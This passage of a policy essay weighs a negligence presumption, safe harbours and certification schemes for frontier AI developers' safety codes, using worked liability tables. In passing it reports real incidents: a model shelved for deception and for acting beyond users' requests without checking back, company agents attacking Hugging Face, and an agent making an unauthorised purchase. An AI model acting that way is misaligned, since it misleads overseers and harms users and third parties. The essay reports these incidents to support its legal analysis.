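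Fear of liability can also discourage useful work. A 2005 survey that Kaplow cites asked Pennsylvania specialists in high-risk fields about defensive medicine, which is treatment chosen mainly to avoid lawsuits. Of the 824 who replied, 93 per cent said they practised it, and 42 per cent said they had restricted their practice in the previous three years, for example by avoiding patients with complicated conditions. These figures probably overstate the normal effect, because doctors had an interest in making malpractice law look harmful and Pennsylvania was then in an insurance crisis, but they do support Kaplow's concern that liability can deter useful work.

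Laboratory work offers weaker support for the theory. In *Injurers versus Victims*, Guerra and Parisi (2022) tested the common assumption that people who risk liability and people who risk uncompensated harm react in the same way, and found qualified support for it. The experiment did not involve a burden of proof or companies, so it bears on the general model but not on the choice between presumptions.

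### What carries over to a few large developers

Professionals move towards a legal standard when they know what it is, and this is the finding most likely to apply to frontier AI developers. These companies employ lawyers to tell them what the standard is, and Ramakrishnan argues that the assumption of rational self-interest is strongest for sophisticated companies. They may respond more strongly than doctors, whose insurers pay most malpractice awards and often charge careful and careless doctors similar premiums. A general counsel could also cite the presumption in internal arguments, since a missed test would leave the company to prove that it had taken reasonable care.

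Other features of the industry weaken the comparison. A surgeon performs the same operation hundreds of times, so hospitals learn how often things go wrong and how much a precaution helps. A developer releases a few models a year, each different from the last, and can only guess at the accident probabilities that the example treats as known. Much of the cost of care also comes from delay. If a month of testing lets a competitor launch first, the developer may lose so much more than $35 million that a presumption making care worth $65 million would not be enough to justify the testing.

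The rule's effect on accidents is also almost impossible to measure because there are so few developers. Detecting a fall in the accident rate from 10 to 6 per cent with the usual statistical confidence would take about 720 releases under the old rule and 720 under the new one. The dozen developers with published frameworks would need many years to produce that many, and by then the models would be too different to compare.

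A legislature that adopted the presumption could still measure what developers do before accidents, such as how often they complete promised tests before release, how much they spend on monitoring, and whether they record their reasons for departing from their codes. Comparing states that adopted the rule with states that did not would be difficult, because a developer usually releases the same model everywhere and would probably adjust its precautions to the strictest large state.

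## How a presumption would change the codes themselves

A developer can avoid the presumption by keeping its promises or by dropping them, and dropping them usually costs less. If it deletes its promise to run a test and then skips the test, it has not departed from its code, so a victim would have to prove negligence without the presumption.

A serious objection to the proposed rule is that it would weaken the codes it depends on. Developers decide what their codes say, and only a specific promise can raise the presumption, so specific promises carry a legal risk that vague ones don't. Developers would therefore promise less, write more vaguely, stay out of shared codes or test less.

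Developers do mostly control how strict their codes are. Anthropic and OpenAI have already loosened some promises without a presumption in place, and California's SB 53 lets large developers decide how demanding their frameworks are. They have less control over the EU Code because no signatory can edit it alone. A developer that dislikes it can only decline to sign, as Meta did.

### A strict code and an empty one

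Suppose one developer promises to run twenty named tests before every release but runs only nineteen. Another promises "appropriate testing" and runs five. Each releases a model whose agent breaks into a hospital's computer systems. The developer that ran nineteen tests faces the presumption if the missing test concerned cyberattacks, but the one that ran five does not, because nobody can point to a promise it broke.

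The developer with the vague code can still be found negligent. Someone it harms can show the jury the other company's list and argue, as Hand did about the tugs' radios, that the more careful operator was right. That argument works only while the strict developer keeps publishing its list. If the presumption leads it to delete the list, people harmed by other developers can no longer use it as a benchmark.

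The invented figures from the spending example illustrate the incentives. Per release, a careless developer expected to pay victims $30 million under the ordinary burden of proof and $80 million under the presumption. A careful one expected to pay $3 million and $15 million respectively, and spent $35 million on its safety programme. Suppose also that careless developers with a strict code depart from it in 60 per cent of their accidents, and careful ones in 20 per cent.

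| Developer | Expected liability with an empty code | With a strict code and no presumption | With a strict code and the presumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | $3 million | $3 million | $5.4 million |
| Careless | $30 million | $30 million | $60 million |

Under the presumption, a careful developer can save $2.4 million per release by deleting the promises from its code, without changing anything it does. A careless developer can save $30 million, so the rule gives the strongest incentive to delete promises to the developers it is supposed to catch. When the cost of the programme is included, the cheapest option is to publish an empty code and skip the programme, which costs $30 million. In this example the objection is correct, because the presumption leads developers to drop their promises without making them more careful.

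A presumption could, however, make a strict code better evidence that a company is careful. Today the evidence is weak because a company can publish such a code at almost no cost. Suppose that under a presumption a strict code cost careless developers $30 million and careful ones $2.4 million, and attracted business worth $10 million. Careful developers would keep their codes and careless ones would not, so customers, insurers and regulators could tell them apart.

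This reply depends on juries recognising care. If careful developers lost 80 per cent of the cases in which they had departed from their codes, a strict code would cost them $9 million instead of $2.4 million, leaving little of the $10 million. Even if the presumption worked, it would rarely help a victim, because the careless developers' codes would contain no promises they could break.

### Vaguer wording, fewer signatures and less testing

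OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published for SB 53 and the EU Code, shows how a company writes when the law will hold it to its words. OpenAI states that it wrote the document to meet "baseline legal requirements". Under the framework, the company estimates risks "where appropriate and practicable", uses "a holistic judgment" to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, and applies the process to models used only inside the company "in some cases". A claimant would struggle to prove a departure from any of these clauses. But the framework also contains firmer commitments, such as recording in writing why a model's remaining risks are acceptable.

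This is moderately good evidence for the objection. OpenAI kept its more ambitious Preparedness Framework alongside the legal document, so the threat of a fine did not make it withdraw its voluntary promises. But SB 53 let the company keep the two documents separate. The proposed rule would cover any published code, so a developer worried about the presumption would have to weaken the voluntary document itself.

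A presumption could weaken shared codes in a different way. OpenAI has announced that it will work with other frontier laboratories on voluntary standards, with or without government support. If breaking those standards raised a presumption of negligence, each participant would have a reason to resist any clause it was not sure of meeting, and the least prepared laboratory could hold back the rest. Developers are less likely to leave a code that benefits them. Signatories to the EU Code, for example, get an easier way to show the Commission that they comply with the AI Act, which may be worth more to them than avoiding a presumption in an American court.

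Developers might test less, depending on the test. Ramakrishnan argues that any tort liability makes it risky for a company to investigate its products, although a company that tests thoroughly can cite its diligence as proof of care. Litigation over toxic substances has long had this problem. Regulators can order makers of cars and consumer products to run tests or issue recalls, but AI developers face much less pressure of that kind. Society also relies on AI developers to discover the risks, because so much of the expertise is inside their companies.

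A presumption would push developers to run the tests they promised, since they would have to justify skipping one, but it would not push them to do exploratory work they never promised. If an engineer wants to test whether a model can deceive its monitors, the legal department may object that the framework does not require the experiment and that a bad result would be awkward in court. I expect promised testing to hold up under the rule and unpromised testing to decline, which worries me because the most serious dangers may be ones that no code covers yet.

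### What codes achieve without the rule

The objection matters only if codes do some good as they are. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reports that OpenAI's own researchers had raised concerns during testing. Ray (2026) explains in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the model showed what OpenAI considered high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what users had asked without checking back for instructions. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company wanted its development to be safe both internally and when it shipped models to users.

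No court ordered this, so a developer's standards can stop a release without a presumption. The standard applied here seems to have been largely internal rather than part of the published code. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets its thresholds by what a model can do, while Jain's explanation concerned how the model behaved. The press reports also mention no published clause that would have forbidden the release.

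OpenAI was also under unusual scrutiny. Its agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, and California's attorney general was investigating. In August, TechSpot reported that the company had announced a slower pace of development just over a week after Senator Bernie Sanders threatened Senate action against companies that did not slow down. The episode is good evidence that a company will sometimes hold back a model under pressure, but only weak evidence that its code alone would lead it to do so.

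Suppose OpenAI had published a numerical limit on deception and GPT-6.1 Astra had narrowly exceeded it. The presumption would have given OpenAI another reason to shelve the model, since releasing it would clearly have violated the code. Ordinary negligence law already gave the company some reason to do so, because a jury would be unlikely to forgive it for releasing a model that had not passed its own safety staff's review. But the presumption would also have led a cautious lawyer to advise against publishing the number.

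Codes also need room to change. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI called its original Preparedness Framework, written mostly in December 2023, obsolete for systems that can hack autonomously, and set new requirements. A company that expects every new promise to be used against it in court will add promises more slowly. That may be the most realistic drawback of the presumption, and nobody would see it because the missing clauses would never have been written.

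### Repairing the trigger

The simplest fix is to apply the presumption only to shared codes, which no developer can rewrite alone. Breaching a shared minimum is also better evidence of negligence than missing one company's goals, since careful developers seldom fall below that minimum. But developers can still refuse to sign, and those that sign will negotiate a lower minimum if breaching it is expensive. This fix would also exclude individual companies' frameworks, which contain most of the specific promises developers have made so far.

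Alternatively, the law could set the minimum content of every code. *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, a federal bill drafted by the policy researcher Dean Ball, would require developers that spend at least $1 billion on frontier research over three years to publish thresholds for dangerous capabilities, evaluation methods, safeguards for each stage, and criteria for halting training or release, and to name the people responsible. The bill goes further than SB 53 by requiring criteria for halting, but each developer would still choose its own. A company could promise to halt only when a model can disable a national power grid, and could then comply for years without having to halt.

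A legislature could close that gap by writing the thresholds and tests into the statute, or by letting an agency do so. But the law would then set the standard itself, and negligence per se would serve much of the presumption's purpose. The repair is therefore strongest where the law requires a developer to make a definite promise on a subject, such as which cyberattack tests it will run before release, but lets the developer decide what to promise.

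A legislature could instead presume negligence against any developer that has no adequate code. This would remove the reward for saying nothing, which is the main objection. California already applies a similar presumption to employers who lack a safeguard the law wants them to have, workers' compensation cover. The weakness is that somebody must decide which codes are adequate. If a court does so after an accident, it has to settle what a good code contains, which is close to deciding what a careful developer would have done. The rule would also be harsh on a small laboratory that has good safety practices but no lawyers, so it should probably apply only above a size threshold like the one in SB 53.

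*The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025), a report from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, suggests presuming liability when an AI agent's departure from published, peer-reviewed reliability methods or industry best practice caused the injury. The developer could rebut the presumption by showing that it had complied or, where no standard existed, that it had maintained reasonable safeguards. Because the standard would come from the scientific literature and industry practice, a company could not remove it by editing its own code. But Haykel also thinks the lack of clear standards for developing AI is a major obstacle to negligence claims, and that lack would make this presumption hard to apply for now.

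Ramakrishnan suggests a related penalty for catastrophes. A legislature could impose extra damages, or make directors personally liable, if a developer failed to use a concrete precaution that at least one comparable developer used and the omission plausibly caused the disaster. A careful company's practice would then bind the careless ones, whatever their codes required. Developers could respond by agreeing, openly or tacitly, that nobody should be the first to adopt a new precaution. But adopting one first would raise rivals' legal risk, and companies are often happy to do that to their competitors.

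Public approval of codes, as in Britain's system for workplace safety, would address the complaint that private companies are writing their own law, because a regulator could refuse to approve an empty code. The regulator would need to work fast and have experts who can tell a good evaluation from a bad one. Anthropic published five versions of its policy in 2026. An agency that took six months to review each version would either delay improvements or leave courts applying a text that the developer had already replaced.

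Finally, the rule could apply only to testable promises. Courts would probably insist on this anyway, because nobody can prove a departure from "a healthy risk culture". This limit would make the rule fairer, but it would also strengthen the incentive to write vaguely, so it doesn't answer the objection by itself. It works better when the law also requires a few testable promises on the subjects that matter most. Ball's bill would forgive minor technical defects in meeting its deadlines if the developer corrects them within 30 days of discovering them. A similar allowance in the presumption would keep most late reports from triggering it.

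### Protecting developers that comply

Some legislators and scholars prefer to reward compliance, usually by giving developers a safe harbour. Most proposals offer more protection than the mildest version, a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, which changes little in a negligence claim because the victim already has to prove carelessness.

| Scheme | What earns the protection | What it protects against | Effect on the hospital's claim |
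|---|---|---|---|
| Ball's private governance proposal | A certificate from a licensed private body | Tort claims over users' misuse of a model | Probably none, because the customer did not misuse the agent |
| California's SB 813 (text of May 2025) | A certificate from a private body chartered by the attorney general | Tort claims for personal injury or property damage | A certified developer could raise it as a defence |
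| Senate AI AGENT Act | A certificate from a recognised body | Findings that an agent provider broke the bill's own duties | None directly |
| Colorado's AI Act (text of 2024) | Compliance with the act's duties | State enforcement over algorithmic discrimination | None |
| Ohio's Data Protection Act | A written cybersecurity programme that reasonably conforms to a recognised framework | Tort claims over data breaches | None for the developer, but the hospital could use it if patients sued |

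Ball's proposal, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, is the most developed. A government commission would license several private bodies to write safety standards and certify developers that chose to join. Each body would audit its developers once a year. A certified developer would be immune from tort claims over misuse by others, unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. It could still be held liable for accidents during its own use of a model, so Hugging Face could sue after an attack like the one in July.

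Ball worries that, without the immunity, juries with no technical knowledge would write the first standards for AI in whatever cases happened to reach them. Ball also justifies the immunity by comparing AI with the telephone network, whose operators do not compensate victims of phone fraud. The comparison is fair for ordinary misuse, such as a fraudster using a chatbot to polish an email. It is less convincing when a model gives a criminal the skill to break into a hospital, which a telephone line does not. The exception for gross negligence would not help much in such cases, because carelessly skipping one test is usually negligence but not gross negligence.

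SB 813 used a similar structure but gave developers broader protection. According to Haykel, the May 2025 text let a certified developer raise an affirmative defence, which the defendant must plead and prove, against claims for injury or property damage. That defence could therefore defeat the hospital's claim even though nobody had misused the agent. The certifying bodies would have to publish annual reports and could withdraw certificates. The attorney general could revoke a body's charter if industry had captured it or its methods had become obsolete.

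The federal AI AGENT Act, which Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026, covers agents that act for consumers online, for example by shopping for them. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, providers would have to protect users' data, follow their instructions, keep auditable records and avoid foreseeable harm. Certification would raise a rebuttable presumption that a provider had met these duties. The Federal Trade Commission would enforce them and could remove a provider from its register. The bill does not settle who bears the loss when an agent acts without authority, so its presumption would have little direct effect on a negligence claim. The bill was still before a Senate committee when the firm wrote.

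Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, contained a true presumption of reasonable care for developers that met its documentation and disclosure requirements. The presumption applied only in actions by the attorney general over algorithmic discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending, and private victims could not sue under the act. Legislators postponed the act in 2025, before it took effect, and continued to debate a rewrite, so the 2024 text is more useful as an example of how to design a presumption than as a guide to current Colorado law.

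Ohio's 2018 cybersecurity statute is an existing law that closely resembles a safe harbour for AI codes. A business that keeps a cybersecurity programme in reasonable conformity with a listed framework, such as NIST's, has an affirmative defence if customers sue in tort after a data breach. The programme can be scaled to the size of the business and the sensitivity of its data, and the business has a year to catch up when the framework changes. Outside organisations write the frameworks, so a company cannot earn the defence by meeting a standard it set for itself. The legislature also declared that the act creates no minimum standard and imposes no liability on businesses without such a programme.

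### Capture and compliance without safety

Critics of these schemes distrust the people who would write and check the standards. Haykel points out that private certifiers need paying clients, so they may compete by being lenient. A developer could then choose the most lenient one and gain legal protection with little effort. The attorney general is supposed to prevent this, but would need technical knowledge to notice that a certifier's methods were out of date.

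Ball anticipated the problem. If a certified developer causes serious harm because its certifier was negligent, the commission can revoke the certifier's licence, and every other developer it had certified loses immunity too. This would give developers a reason to avoid lax certifiers. Ball calls this a blunt instrument, and I suspect it would be too blunt to use. If one body certified three of the largest developers, revoking its licence would expose all three to lawsuits at once, and a commission might well decide that a warning was enough.

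Certifiers could also be captured through their staff. People who understand frontier models have often worked for the companies that build them, and some still hold shares. Ball suggests making certifiers' staff sell such holdings, barring recent industry employees from certifiers' boards, and capping the proportion of staff with industry experience. These rules are sensible, but the stricter they are, the fewer qualified people a certifier can hire.

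The same criticism applies to the proposed presumption if it depends on codes that the industry writes, but the effect on victims differs. If developers capture a code that can only be used against them, victims lose the presumption but keep the ordinary negligence claim. If the captured code protects developers, victims lose that claim too. A legislature should therefore demand much more independence from the people who write a protective code.

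Even honest certifiers can approve unsafe systems. In February 2025 Operator, an experimental OpenAI agent, spent $31.43 of a Washington Post reporter's money on eggs without permission. OpenAI had built a safeguard against unauthorised purchases, but it failed to prevent this one. Haykel cites the incident to argue that the science is too immature to justify immunity, and adds that better models could make an audit obsolete within weeks or months. A developer might hold a valid annual certificate while its staff know of a danger the audit never considered.

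Narrower protection would do less harm. Haykel suggests capping a certified developer's damages, or protecting the developer only from claims by customers who had agreed to use its product. A federal bill, the RISE Act, would grant immunity only for errors that occur when licensed professionals such as doctors or lawyers use AI, and only if the developer publishes detailed documentation. Protecting developers only from customers' claims seems the best of these options. Customers can read the terms and choose another supplier, and the hospital, which never chose the agent, would keep its whole claim.

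### Using the penalty and the protection together

Combining the penalty with the protection might correct the faults of each. The penalty makes a strict code expensive, and the protection could offset that expense. Suppose a careful developer that complied with an approved code lost 1 per cent of cases instead of 5, and a careless one that complied lost 10 per cent instead of 30. The table extends the invented figures above. Each total includes expected liability and, where the developer buys it, the $35 million programme.

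| Rule | No approved code, no programme | No approved code, programme | Approved strict code, no programme | Approved strict code, programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for departures | $30 million | $38 million | $60 million | $40.4 million |
| Penalty, and protection for compliance | $30 million | $38 million | $52 million | $38.5 million |
| Penalty, and a presumption against developers without an approved code | $80 million | $50 million | $60 million | $40.4 million |
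| All three | $80 million | $50 million | $52 million | $38.5 million |

Adding protection for compliance to the penalty cuts the cost of a strict code for a careful developer from $2.4 million to about $0.5 million. The cheapest choice is still to have no approved code and skip the programme, unless the law presumes negligence by developers without an approved code. With that presumption, the cheapest choice is to adopt a strict code and pay for the programme, whether or not the law also protects compliance.

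Protection is therefore a useful extra that might win developers' support for the rest, but it can't replace the penalty for staying out. It is also dangerous if it covers codes that developers write for themselves. A careless developer could cut its expected liability from $30 million to $10 million by always complying with its own empty code, which would reward the conduct that the critics predict.

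Legislatures have seldom both protected those who follow a standard and let claimants use violations against those who don't. Ohio's business defence and Maine's scheme for doctors gave the protection but barred claimants from using violations, probably because businesses and doctors would otherwise have opposed the laws. Frontier developers would presumably ask for the same terms. A legislature that refused would need a public body able to judge whether a code was strict enough. Developers would contest that body's decisions, because on these figures approval is worth tens of millions of dollars per release to a careless company.
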